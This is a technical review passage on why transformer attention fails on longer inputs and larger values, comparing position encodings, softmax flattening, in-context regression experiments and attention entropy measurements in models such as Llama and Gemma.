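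Softmax helped in this task. The model without it failed at 48 tokens because nothing suppressed the scores that training had left unconstrained at new distances. Softmax suppresses such scores exponentially as long as the correct token's score leads by a clear margin. However, Sabbaghi and colleagues have proved that a linear model with relative positions does extrapolate on a different task.

### Which position rules transfer

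The copying task suits RoPE because the required distance never changes. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, prove more generally which rules a head can carry over to longer inputs when its scores depend only on position. They fit the head at a short length, apply the same parameters to a longer input, and count the new positions at which the correct token still has the highest score.

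Under the first theorem, a head solves the longer input if it is correct by a positive margin at every new position. Earlier positions stay correct because, in a text-generating model, they never attend to later tokens. The second theorem covers relative encodings whose score has a single highest peak at some distance. A head with such an encoding transfers to longer inputs if and only if the task requires the same distance at nearly all new positions and the encoding can put its peak at that distance.

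| What the head must find | Relative encoding | Learned absolute encoding, last vector reused |
|---|---|---|
| A token a fixed distance back | Transfers, if the encoding can peak there | Fails, because all new positions look alike |
| A token at a fixed position, such as the first | Fails in practice | Transfers |
| A token whose distance grows with length, as in copying a whole text | Fails | Fails |

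The entry "fails in practice" means that a working score exists but training doesn't find it. A rotary score that keeps rising with distance could find the first token at the lengths tested, but the trained score doesn't. The share of new positions it got right fell from 0.80 at 30 tokens to 0.04 at 512. ALiBi has a different limit because its score is linear in distance. The score always peaks at the nearest or farthest token, so a single head can't pick out the token one place back.

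Han and colleagues compared these predictions with 2,625 measurements on small transformers trained on up to 20 tokens. In one-head models, 6 of the 35 combinations of encoding and task generalised, and their measure separated these from the other 29 without error. A simple rule of thumb about encodings and tasks did about as well. Deeper models avoided some of the predicted failures by using the content of tokens. At 60 tokens, ALiBi models with one head copied the previous token with 18% accuracy, and those with two layers of four heads reached 100%.

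The theory depends only on which token has the highest score, so flattening does not cause the predicted failures, which would remain even at zero temperature. A head that passes the theory's test can still put less attention weight on the right token as n grows. The trained models in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* also needed different position encodings for different tasks.

### New distances without added tokens

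In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) separated flattening from unseen positions by keeping every input at 256 tokens. They trained eight-layer models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them at other delays. Accuracy was high within the trained range and fell outside it. Models with RoPE did worst, and models with no position encoding did best.

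The number of tokens never changed, so extra tokens in the softmax can't explain the errors. RoPE failed here but succeeded in the fixed-distance task because these tests changed the distance. Training on a wider range of delays extended the range that worked, but by less than the increase in delays.

### Models without position encoding

If a model has no positional encoding, flattening should be the most likely cause of its failures on longer inputs. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) found that models without positional encoding handled longer inputs better than models with any explicit encoding on a set of reasoning-like tasks.

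Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, trained a language model of ordinary design, with 1.1 billion parameters and no position encoding, on sequences of 2,048 tokens. They used the settings of an existing RoPE model. The table gives perplexity on books.

| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 14.5 | 491.4 |
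| No position encoding | 14.6 | 326.9 |
| No position encoding, scores multiplied by 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 |

In the model without position encoding, perplexity began to climb at about 2,400 tokens, and the average entropy of the attention weights began to rise sharply at the same point. Multiplying every score by 1.2 removed nearly all the damage at 4,096 tokens. This is about the size of correction that flattening would require, since it turns a score lead of 5 into a lead of 6, and keeping the same weight against twice as many equal competitors takes an extra 0.69. Flattening therefore accounts for most of this failure, in the sense that sharper weights undo it.

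Flattening doesn't fully explain why the failure starts where it does. Nothing in the softmax formula changes at the training length, so added tokens alone should flatten attention smoothly. A sudden change just past 2,048 tokens suggests that the attention scores changed too. This may happen because a text-generating model can infer position without a position encoding, since later tokens have more tokens to attend to.

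*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a model without position encoding still represents positions internally. Small networks trained to read a token's position from the model's internal vectors had 47% less error than always guessing the same position. As the model trained from 10,000 to 30,000 steps, positions became easier to read. Its average accuracy on retrieval tasks rose from 82% to 89% at 8,192 tokens, its training length, but fell from 42% to 1% at about 128,000 tokens. The model reads only a limited number of text blocks per query, so growing competition within the softmax is unlikely to explain the fall.

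### Chain-of-thought tasks

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so harder problems produce longer inputs. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer softmax transformer with no position encoding on such a task. The prompt lists rules that each turn the value of one variable into the value of the next, and the model writes the values one by one.

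At each step, the model needs two clauses, the one with the next rule and the one with the current value. Once the feedforward step has learned to apply a rule, it works the same way at any length. Success on longer problems therefore requires that the attention weight on those two clauses doesn't vanish as others accumulate. If training on two-step problems leaves a share ε of the weight on other clauses, the share at length L is at most about

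L / (L + 1/ε)

apart from constants. With ε = 0.001, this is 9% at 100 steps and 50% at 1,000.

How small ε becomes depends on the rules. When exactly one rule leads from any value to any other, as with rotations of a dial, only the right clause gives the right answer, and training makes ε very small. Huang and colleagues prove that the model then solves problems up to a length that grows as a power of the vocabulary size. When the rules are all permutations of five values, 24 of the 120 rules turn one given value into another. Attending to a wrong clause can then still produce the right answer, so training does less to sharpen attention. For these rules, the proof guarantees correct answers only up to twice the training length.

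Models trained on five-step problems stayed nearly perfect up to 160 steps with the rotations but not with the permutations. Retraining the model on its own solutions at 10, 20 and 40 steps brought its accuracy on the permutation task to a similar level. The attention weight on the relevant clauses fell between 10 and 20 steps, as the analysis predicts. The guarantee is compatible with the proof that attention must flatten, because the learned score gap is fixed after training. This gap grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so the length it can support grows as a power of the vocabulary size.

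### A test for the two causes

Unseen positions should make accuracy drop abruptly at the first length where they appear, while flattening should make it decline gradually with n, with no special change at the training length. Hu and colleagues produced both patterns in language models with 345 million parameters trained on 8,192 tokens. One model used RoPE, and another used HoPE, which keeps only the rotations that complete a turn within 4,096 tokens, so no angle is new on a longer input. A third column shows the HoPE model with its queries multiplied by a factor that rises slowly with position, reaching about 1.2 at 65,536 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent for retrieving one hidden item, then for a version with several similar items.

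| Tokens | RoPE | HoPE | HoPE, sharpened scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 |
| 16,384 | 0 / 0 | 99 / 92 | 100 / 98 |
| 32,768 | 0 / 0 | 75 / 4 | 100 / 97 |
| 65,536 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 100 / 83 |
| 131,072 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 98 / 48 |

The entropy of the HoPE model's attention rose by 0.71 when the length first doubled and by about 0.96 in each of the next two doublings. If the attention had spread over twice as many tokens in the same proportions, its entropy would have risen by 0.69 each time.

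The shape of an accuracy curve can be misleading, however. The HoPE model's attention flattened steadily, but its accuracy on single items fell from 75% to 1% in one doubling. An abrupt failure can also look gradual. In the fixed-distance study, a two-layer model with absolute positions had accuracies of 0.66, 0.51 and 0.37 at 24, 32 and 48 tokens. The model was right at the 16 trained positions and near chance at the rest, so its average accuracy over n tokens fell roughly as 16/n. Measuring accuracy at each position would have shown the abrupt drop.

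Entropy has a similar weakness, because unseen angles can also flatten attention. In a RoPE model that reads a limited number of blocks, entropy changed by 2.37 at 16,384 tokens, the first doubling of length, and by less at greater lengths. A gradual decline in accuracy may also come from ranking errors. Another block-reading model kept its entropy almost constant, but its accuracy on single items fell from 89% to 25% between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, as the block with the answer ranked first less often.

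Changing the scores directly gives stronger evidence than the shape of a curve. Sharpening restored accuracy in the HoPE model and in the language model without position encoding. In the RoPE model that Wang and colleagues tested, multiplying the scores by factors from 0.8 to 1.4 barely changed the point of failure. Hu and colleagues slowed the rotations in their RoPE model with YaRN, which also sharpens the scores slightly. Single-item accuracy at 16,384 tokens rose from 0% to 99%.

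## Small-model experiments with larger input values

Sharpening the attention scores repaired several models that failed on longer inputs. But in the most thorough study of larger values, neither flattening the scores nor training models without softmax fixed the failures. Flattening should have fixed them if larger values cause failures by concentrating attention on one token. Prompts that contain one very large number among ordinary ones provide better evidence against softmax.

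### Straight lines and polynomials

Naim and colleagues (2026), in a revision of Naim and Asher's *Analyzing limits for in-context learning* (2025), trained transformers from scratch to learn polynomials in context. Each model had 12 layers, eight heads and vectors of 256 numbers, and most models learned polynomials of only one degree, between 1 and 6. A prompt listed up to about 40 inputs with their outputs, then gave a new input, and the model had to predict its output. Training took 500,000 steps, each with 64 new prompts. The inputs and the polynomials' coefficients were random numbers between −1 and 1.

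During testing, the inputs stayed in this range, but the researchers drew the coefficients from −σ to σ. The data contain no noise, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, recovers the line exactly from two examples at any σ. The table gives the transformers' mean squared error, both as a raw value and as a share of the error from always answering 0.

| σ | Straight lines, error | Share of the error from answering 0 | Degree 6, error | Share of the error from answering 0 |
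|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.37 | 4.4 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 27 | 0.65 | 38 | 0.60 |

The shares matter because larger coefficients produce larger outputs, and so larger squared errors. A model with constant relative accuracy would have 100 times the squared error at σ = 10 that it had at σ = 1. For straight lines, the error grew about three-million-fold, and at σ = 10 the model did only about a third better than always answering 0.

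Naim and colleagues found a similar result on a harder task, in which small random neural networks that each took ten numbers as input computed the outputs. Multiplying the outputs by 10 raised the transformer's error from 23% to 79% of the error from always answering 0. Widening the inputs to only three times the training range raised it almost as much, to 77%. Neither longer training nor a larger model made much difference in the polynomial experiments.

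Widening the training range of both inputs and coefficients to −10 to 10 reduced the error on straight lines at σ = 10 from 27 to 0.49, but raised the error at σ = 1 from 0.000009 to 0.13. Training on −100 to 100 gave errors above 2,000 at every σ from 1 to 10. Naim and colleagues don't treat this last result as evidence against the architecture, because such a range also makes the training targets vary enormously.

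### Predictions that don't scale with the examples

Another test multiplied every example output and the correct answer by the same factor, α. Suppose a prompt shows that 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.6 gives 0.3, then asks about 0.8, for which the answer is 0.4. With α = 10, the example outputs become 1 and 3, and the answer becomes 4. Naim and colleagues measured how much the average size of the predictions grew, relative to α. This ratio was 1 for least squares, but for the transformer it fell well below 1 as α increased, so the transformer's predictions were too small.

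Normalisation before attention could produce this pattern by itself, because it bounds the examples' total effect on the prediction. Removing the final normalisation layer and retraining didn't restore the scaling.

Naim and colleagues also divided each prompt's outputs by their own scale, then multiplied the prediction by that scale. This reduced the error far outside the training range but raised it to 0.10 within the range. Unfamiliar output sizes therefore explain only part of the failure.

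Some of this failure would appear even in an ideal learner. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) describes transformers trained on prompts whose hidden linear function came from a fixed list. The best predictor for such data weights each function on the list by how well it fits the examples. The transformer was fairly sensitive to rescaling the hidden functions, and the best predictor behaved similarly. A model that has learned its training distribution well has learned that large coefficients don't occur. The best predictor was less sensitive to larger inputs, so a transformer's trouble with them is harder to attribute to its training distribution.

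### Attempts to undo the concentration

Naim and colleagues kept the examples in the training range and drew only the query from [−σ, σ]. As σ rose, the gap between the two highest attention scores in the first layer grew sharply, and the effective context size in that layer fell to about 1.8 at σ = 9.

That measurement covers only the first of 12 layers. In the first version of the study, attention maps suggested that the models solved the problem mainly in their last layer. Later heads may therefore have used many examples, so the prediction may not depend on only two tokens.

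The researchers then tried to repair the models in several ways:

- **Smoothing after training.** They divided the scores of a trained model by a temperature between 2 and 1,000,000. At the highest temperature, all tokens get practically equal weight.
- **Training with a different attention rule.** The alternatives were softmax at a different temperature, linear attention (which uses the scores without softmax), sparsemax, 1.5-entmax and CosFormer, which replaces the exponential with weights based on cosines.
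- **Removing other parts.** They trained models without the final normalisation layer and small models without feedforward steps.
- **Removing attention.** A "set regressor" encodes each example with a feedforward network, averages the results and passes the average to a second network with the query. It has no attention and no normalisation.
- **Building in the fitting rule.** In a hybrid model, a transformer turns the inputs into features, and ridge regression, a form of least squares that slightly penalises large coefficients, fits the example outputs to them.

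The table gives the mean squared error on straight lines. The last row is the expected error from always answering 0.

| Model | Uses softmax | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Yes | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27 |
| Same model, temperature 2 after training | Yes | 0.0002 | 0.64 | 30 |
| Same model, temperature 20 after training | Yes | 0.15 | 2.1 | 37 |
| Same model, temperature 1,000,000 after training | Yes | 0.27 | 2.9 | 41 |
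| Trained with a different softmax temperature | Yes | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30 |
| Trained with linear attention | No | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 30 |
| Trained with sparsemax | No | 0.0001 | 0.68 | 33 |
| Trained with 1.5-entmax | No | 0.000004 | 0.76 | 28 |
| Trained with CosFormer | No | 0.000007 | 0.77 | 38 |
| Trained without final normalisation | Yes | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 36 |
| Two layers, no feedforward steps | Yes | below 0.005 | 0.83 | 39 |
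| Set regressor | No | 0.00007 | 2.3 | 42 |
| Hybrid with ridge regression | Yes | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Always answering 0 | No | 0.44 | 4.0 | 44 |

Doubling the temperature after training raised or lowered the error by at most about 15% at any σ from 3 to 10. Stronger smoothing increased the error at every σ. A trained model depends on its uneven weights, so flattening them can remove useful selection along with any harmful concentration. Models trained with the other attention rules avoid this problem because the rest of the network can adapt during training, but they also failed.

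Linear attention has no exponential that could concentrate the weights, but its errors on larger coefficients were about the same size as those of softmax attention, so softmax is not necessary for the failure. The set regressor did worse than the standard transformer at every σ. Naim and colleagues also replaced the linear maps that turn numbers into vectors, and vectors back into predictions, with small nonlinear networks, and the error at σ = 10 was 31.

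These comparisons can't rule out harm from softmax. If several parts of a transformer each limit its predictions, removing softmax alone might not improve the predictions, because the other limits would remain.

#### The output ceiling

Final normalisation is one such limit because it caps the size of every prediction. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024), an earlier study from the same group, found that predictions did not go beyond boundary values set by the smallest and largest values in training. In one comparison, a larger model's predictions stopped at about ±13.7 and a smaller model's at about ±12.

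The first version of the polynomial study treated normalisation as the main source of this limit and reported better results without it. The revision distinguishes the limit from the wider failure. Retraining without the final normalisation layer roughly halved the already small error at σ = 1 but raised the error at σ = 10 from 27 to 36. Deleting the layer from a trained model gave an error of 434 at σ = 1, because the decoder had been trained on normalised vectors.

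Naim and colleagues also doubled the layer's learned gains after training, which enlarges the range of possible outputs. This cut the error at σ = 10 from 27 to 17 but raised the error at σ = 1 to 0.73. The improvement at σ = 10 is consistent with the finding that predictions were too small. Training with larger gains from the start didn't help at any large σ. The layer's output range is therefore limited, but the errors don't come only from correct answers being cut off at that limit.

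#### Why the hybrid works

In the hybrid, the transformer reads only the inputs and produces 16 features for each. Only the ridge regression uses the example outputs. Its prediction is a weighted sum of those outputs, with weights that depend only on the features, so multiplying all the outputs by α multiplies the prediction by α. The error grew by about a factor of 100 between σ = 1 and σ = 10, which matches the square of the tenfold increase in scale.

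The built-in rule reduces accuracy in the training range, where the hybrid's error was nearly 80 times that of the plain transformer. The experiment shows that a model can handle larger coefficients when its design includes the right fitting rule. It doesn't show how softmax behaves on larger inputs, because the hybrid's 12 softmax attention layers never receive the enlarged outputs and the inputs stay between −1 and 1.

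### Enlarged queries and enlarged coefficients

Naim and colleagues measured concentration with enlarged queries and ordinary examples. But when they tried to repair it with smoothing and the other attention rules, they enlarged the coefficients instead, which makes the example outputs larger while the query stays between −1 and 1. They didn't report the effective context size in this second setting.

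So smoothing failed to repair errors under a shift that nobody had shown to concentrate attention. Nobody has tested whether it would help with an enlarged query, where attention does concentrate. Enlarged outputs may also concentrate attention, since each output has its own token, but this needs to be measured separately.

The effect of smoothing could depend greatly on the choice of shift. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derived the temperature that minimises the error of a one-layer model on linear regression. Their model represents each example as a single token that holds both input and output, has no normalisation, and replaces softmax with an approximation.

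Their formula becomes short in a simple case. Assume that the data have no noise, that inputs and coefficients are centred on zero and vary equally in every direction, and that the model compares inputs by their plain dot product times a constant. The best temperature is then proportional to

s²(1 + d/l)

where s is the scale of the inputs, d is the number of components in each input and l is the number of tokens. Tripling all the inputs calls for a temperature nine times as high, which cancels the growth of the scores. The scale of the coefficients drops out entirely, so enlarging them calls for no change of temperature. By this formula, Naim and colleagues tested smoothing on the shift where it had the least to offer.

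The formula is only a rough guide to their transformers. It approximates softmax in a way that makes the prediction change in proportion to one over the temperature, so it leaves out the extreme concentration of attention that ordinary softmax can produce. It also assumes that the query and the examples come from the same distribution, but Naim and colleagues enlarged only the query when they measured attention.

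*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) shows that a trained one-layer linear attention model still works when only the query comes from a different distribution, but fails when all the inputs in the prompt do. In its simplest form, such a model multiplies each example's output by the dot product of that example's input and the query, then averages the results. If only the query becomes ten times larger, so does the prediction, which is correct for a straight line through zero. If all the inputs double, the example outputs double too, so the prediction grows eightfold when it should only double.

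The one-layer linear model still failed after training on varied input distributions, although larger nonlinear transformers were more robust. Removing softmax therefore doesn't protect a model against larger input values in general. Linear attention does have an advantage when only the query is enlarged, which is the case where the lemma on large queries predicts that an unnormalised softmax layer stops using the examples.

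### Unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size

Models can also fail on inputs that are no larger than those in training. Naim and colleagues trained a model on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The error rose sharply once the inputs became negative, even though their magnitudes were in the same range. They also trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 with coefficients from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. It fitted the line 1.5x + 1.5 accurately on inputs within the training range and failed abruptly once they left that range.

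*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) independently reports a similar failure. Each prompt contained 40 examples, and each input had 20 components. The training inputs all lay in a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. The test inputs also came from the orthogonal 10-dimensional subspace and from the full space.

Given enough examples, least squares works equally well in any of these spaces, but the transformer was accurate only on inputs similar to its training inputs. Inputs from the half it hadn't trained on have the same average size as the training inputs, so larger values can't explain this failure. Restricting the functions instead of the inputs had a very similar effect. Even on familiar data, the transformer's error with many examples was orders of magnitude higher than least squares' error.

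Hill and colleagues found that the model's internal vectors varied mainly along the same two directions for prompts from the training distribution, but not for unfamiliar prompts. A measure of this pattern correlated strongly with low error. This suggests that the model learned representations that suit only familiar prompts, although it doesn't show which part of the network is responsible for the failure.

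*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which introduced this kind of regression experiment, had reported more encouraging results, with errors on shifted prompts rising gradually and staying close to those of least squares. Hill and colleagues suggest that the model performed well because the shift was between the examples and the query within a prompt, rather than between training and test prompts.

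### One large number among ordinary ones

The experiments in *SSA*, by an overlapping group of researchers, provide the most direct evidence that concentration causes errors. The task is to determine whether every number in a list is positive or, in a second version, whether at least one is. The main model again had 12 layers and eight heads. It trained on lists of 11 to 40 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and was tested on lists of up to 200 numbers from distributions up to 30 times as wide.

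The model did well on lists much longer than any in training when the numbers came from the training distribution. It failed when a list contained one or more numbers far outside that distribution. In one example, the final number was 70, and the attention layer gave it nearly all the weight. The model then answered that every number was positive, although the list contained negative numbers.

The model could recognise the sign of a large number. Given a single number, it identified the sign correctly in all 64 test cases at each of 29 scales. The problem was that it didn't combine this information with the rest of the list.

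The success on longer lists may be weak evidence about flattening. The prompts place an answer after each number. If each answer covers all the numbers so far, as in the researchers' prompts for language models, the model needs only the previous answer and the latest number, however long the list is. The failure with 70 is then even more striking, because the model did not use one of the two tokens it needed.

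The same study tested one outlier in the straight-line task. Inputs and coefficients came from the standard normal distribution, except for the first input in the prompt, which came from a distribution up to 100 times as wide.

| Standard deviation of the first input | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 2.20 |

One extreme example was enough to make the model no better on average than always answering 0, which would give an expected error of 2 here. This happened even though all the later examples were ordinary and any two of them determine the line. In one case, with f(x) = x and the inputs 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42, the model predicted 2.15 for 0.78 and 0.96 for 0.26.

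These tests are better suited than the tests with larger coefficients to attributing errors to concentrated attention, because most of the prompt is familiar, the correct answer remains easy to work out, and the attention map in the published example shows where the weight went. The researchers didn't redistribute the weights in that prompt to see whether the answer would change, so the evidence linking the attention map to the error is still only correlational.

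Their claim that the concentration is inevitable is also too strong, because normalisation before attention removes most of the extra length of a large number's vector. The number 70 may have received the weight because its normalised vector pointed in a direction that was rare in training.

Without normalisation, a large number would dominate the output even if all the attention weights were equal. In an equal average of 40 numbers, a value of 70 contributes 1.75, while the other 39, drawn from the training distribution, typically contribute about 0.16 in total.

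The study attributes the failure to attention because models without feedforward layers failed in the same way and models without attention couldn't learn the tasks at all. But the models without feedforward layers still had parts other than softmax. The set regressor also learned straight lines in its training range without attention, so a model needs some way to combine examples, but it doesn't have to be attention.

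In *Tropical Attention*, Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) attribute failures on large values to softmax weights that are too even rather than too sharp. They use the term value generalisation for performance on numbers larger than any in training at the same sequence length. They study algorithms such as finding the k-th smallest number, where many steps take a maximum or minimum, and argue that softmax blurs these choices because it always gives some weight to the wrong items. A failure on large values therefore doesn't show by itself whether the weights were too sharp or too even.

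### Llama models on the same tasks

*SSA* also tested the list task on two of Meta's 2024 language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a True or False for the first number, the first two numbers, and so on through the whole list. The smaller model did poorly both on numbers outside the standard normal distribution and on longer lists. The larger one did better on those numbers but also failed on longer lists.

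Fine-tuning the smaller model on 26,000 lists of up to 40 numbers taught it to handle large numbers, but it still failed on lists longer than those in its training data.

| Model | Large numbers | Longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | Fails | Succeeds with familiar numbers |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples in the prompt | Fails | Fails |
| Llama 3.3 70B, five examples in the prompt | Better than the 8B model | Fails |
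| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Succeeds | Fails |

The study takes these results as evidence that the failure isn't a matter of scale. However, the fine-tuned model's strengths and weaknesses are the reverse of the small transformer's. We would expect this if large vectors cause the small transformer's errors, since a Llama model reads numbers as text.

The failures on longer lists have several possible causes. A list of 200 numbers requires 200 answers in the right order, and the prompt forbade explanations and code, so the models couldn't write out intermediate steps. The models may have lost track of their position in the list, or their attention may have flattened. The researchers didn't publish attention measurements for these models, and they could run only a few test lists for each combination of length and scale.

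Llama 3.3 70B was also tested on the straight-line task, with five examples of the task in its prompt. Its error was 0.002 at σ = 1, 5.5 at σ = 2, 3.2 at σ = 3 and 48 at σ = 10. The small softmax model trained on standard normal data had errors of 0.00008, 0.0003, 0.006 and 45 at the same values. Llama was much worse at σ = 2 and σ = 3, just outside the small model's training range, and about equally bad at σ = 10. Llama's error fell between σ = 2 and σ = 3, which suggests that a few badly wrong answers strongly affect the averages.

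The researchers also tried to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on this task, but it returned lists of varying length instead of one number. It never learned the basic output format, so its errors give no information about the effect of large values.

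## Measurements inside pretrained language models

When a language model's parameters are public, anyone can run a text through it and record every head's scores and attention weights. These records show whether attention flattens in models trained on ordinary text. With closed models such as GPT and Gemini, outside researchers see only the answers, so they can measure how accuracy changes with length but can't see the attention weights.

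### Entropy on longer inputs

Attention entropy is easy to misread when inputs differ in length, because its maximum is ln n for n tokens and it can rise just because there are more of them. Suppose a head gives half its weight to the relevant token and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. Its entropy is 4.2 at 1,024 tokens and 6.6 at 131,072, although the relevant token's weight is the same. Dividing by ln n gives 0.60 and 0.56, which removes the apparent flattening.

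Even the corrected entropy doesn't show which tokens get the weight. A head with all its weight on the wrong token still has an entropy of 0. The weight on the relevant token is more informative, but researchers can measure it only in tests where they know which token is relevant.

Veličković and colleagues prompted Gemma 2B for the maximum of increasingly long lists of numbers. The entropy of the first layer's attention heads rose with the length of the list, as the flattening proof would suggest. But the curves show raw entropy, so some or all of the rise could come from the larger token count. They also cover only the first of 18 layers, which is probably too early for the model to compare whole numbers, since these often span several tokens.

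Hu and colleagues provide figures that allow the correction. They measured their full-attention HoPE model, trained on 8,192-token inputs, on passages of different lengths. They lengthened the passages only by adding earlier text, so the last 16 tokens, which served as the queries, stayed the same.

| | 8,192 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 4.44 | 7.07 |
| Largest possible entropy, ln n | 9.01 | 11.09 |
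| Share of the maximum | 49% | 64% |
| Number of equally weighted tokens with the same entropy | 85 | 1,180 |

The rise of 2.63 is more than the 2.08 (ln 8) that making the input eight times as long could add by itself, so attention flattened in relative terms too. But this model was running far beyond its training length, so its behaviour there is little evidence of how attention behaves at lengths seen in training.

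### Differences between heads

Averaging attention entropy over heads can hide large differences between them. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In some heads, which they call rigid, entropy stayed below 0.00001 throughout the input. In the others, which they call dynamic, entropy changed considerably from one part of the input to the next.

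An entropy below 0.00001 means that one token has more than 99.9999% of the weight. Its score must then be at least 14 higher than the next token's, a gap about as large as the widest score spread in Gemma 2B. The same head could be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so a test on a few sample texts can't show which heads will stay sharp.

The number of rigid heads is uncertain because Xu and colleagues didn't compute entropy from the full attention matrix. To save time, they replaced each segment of queries and each block of keys with vectors of their largest and smallest entries. Their published procedure also omits the division by √d. If their code omits it too, the scores are about 11 times too large, which would make many heads look more concentrated than they are.

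Low entropy can also mean that a head is nearly idle. Many heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens of the input, known as attention sinks. Every later token can attend to these, and they take up weight when nothing else is relevant. A head that attends mostly to a sink can keep low entropy at any input length without retrieving anything. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that a model gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of its context after standard fine-tuning. A training method designed to counter this raised the share to 41.4%.

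### Training on longer sequences

The proofs limit attention weights only for a given spread of scores, and training can widen that spread. Two studies from 2026 suggest that training on longer sequences sharpens attention.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens. They measured the share of attention weights close to zero, using cut-offs of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001. Models trained on longer sequences had a larger share of near-zero weights at every test length from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and their attention entropy was lower.

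The entropy result matters more than the sparsity result at the first cut-off. Equal weights over 8,192 tokens are about 0.00012 each, so a head that weighted every token equally would count as fully sparse at a cut-off of 0.001. Entropy doesn't have this problem, because the models are compared on inputs of the same length.

Unseen positions could explain part of the difference, since an input of 8,192 tokens has many positions that a model trained on 256 tokens was never trained on. But the pattern also held on inputs of 512 tokens, where only the model trained on 256 tokens was beyond its training length. Muhtar and colleagues attribute the sparsity partly to softmax itself, which they believe gives more peaked weights over longer sequences. With fixed scores, however, longer sequences give less peaked weights, because every added token takes weight from the highest-scoring one. The sharper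 attention must therefore come from the scores that the models learned.

Sharper attention didn't always come with better predictions. Perplexity fell from 18.5 for the model trained on sequences of 256 tokens to 14.5 for those trained on 2,048 and 4,096, then rose to 16.3 for the one trained on 8,192. Muhtar and colleagues suspect that very long sequences dampen the network's internal signals too much. They also kept the computing budget constant, so the 8,192-token model received only a quarter as many training steps as the 2,048-token model, which may have raised its perplexity too.

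#### Head dimension and retrieval

The second study compares the same models before and after long-context training. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, first trained models on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144. The models differed only in how they split a fixed attention budget, either among many heads with short query vectors or among a few heads with long ones. Three quarters of the layers attended only to the latest 512 tokens, and the rest to the whole input.

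The researchers recorded attention in the smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter models as the models began to answer retrieval questions about texts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. These texts were 8 and 16 times the original training length but well within the length used in the later long-context training. Entropy was lower after the long-context training for every head size, which is direct evidence that training can counteract flattening at the lengths it includes.

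Entropy fell even with all the query, key, value and output matrices frozen during the second stage, though it fell further when they were trainable. In these models, a normalisation layer with learned gains rescales every query and key, and these gains stayed trainable. The model could therefore enlarge its scores by raising the gains alone, and the vectors entering attention could also change.

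Attention was uneven but still spread over many tokens. On average, the 10,000 tokens with the largest weights held most of the total weight, or 31% of the tokens in an input of 32,000 and 15% in one of 64,000. Answering a retrieval question may not require sharp attention in most heads. Tokui and colleagues found only six to eight retrieval heads in each of the smaller models, which they defined as heads whose strongest attention often falls on the hidden item while the model copies it.

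They tested retrieval with RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks, most of which hide one or more items in a long text. The table gives scores out of 100 after long-context training. Each overall score is an average over seven lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens.

| Length of a query vector | Full-attention heads, 0.6B model | Retrieval heads, 0.6B model | Overall score, 0.6B model | Overall score, 3B model | 3B model at 262,144 tokens |
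|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 31 | 36 | 15 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 35 | 37 | 17 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 41 | 51 | 24 |

Models with fewer, wider heads retrieved better, but average entropy doesn't explain why. The models with vectors of 256 and 512 numbers had similar entropies at both lengths, although their overall scores differed by six points. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each larger model had only one training run, and the smaller models' scores varied by 4 to 8 points between runs with the same settings.

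The last column shows that training at a given length doesn't guarantee good performance at that length. The best model scored 24 at 262,144 tokens, the length of its training sequences, but it had only 3 billion parameters and trained on only about 30,000 of those sequences.

### Benchmark scores by length

When an input is longer than any in training, its later positions are new to the model, and training hasn't adjusted the attention scores to the competition from the extra tokens. Within the training length, the model has been trained on both conditions, so a decline means that the adjustment was incomplete or that the task itself became harder. Companies advertise a maximum input length for closed models but rarely publish how much training took place near it, so outsiders often can't tell whether a failure occurred within or beyond the training length.

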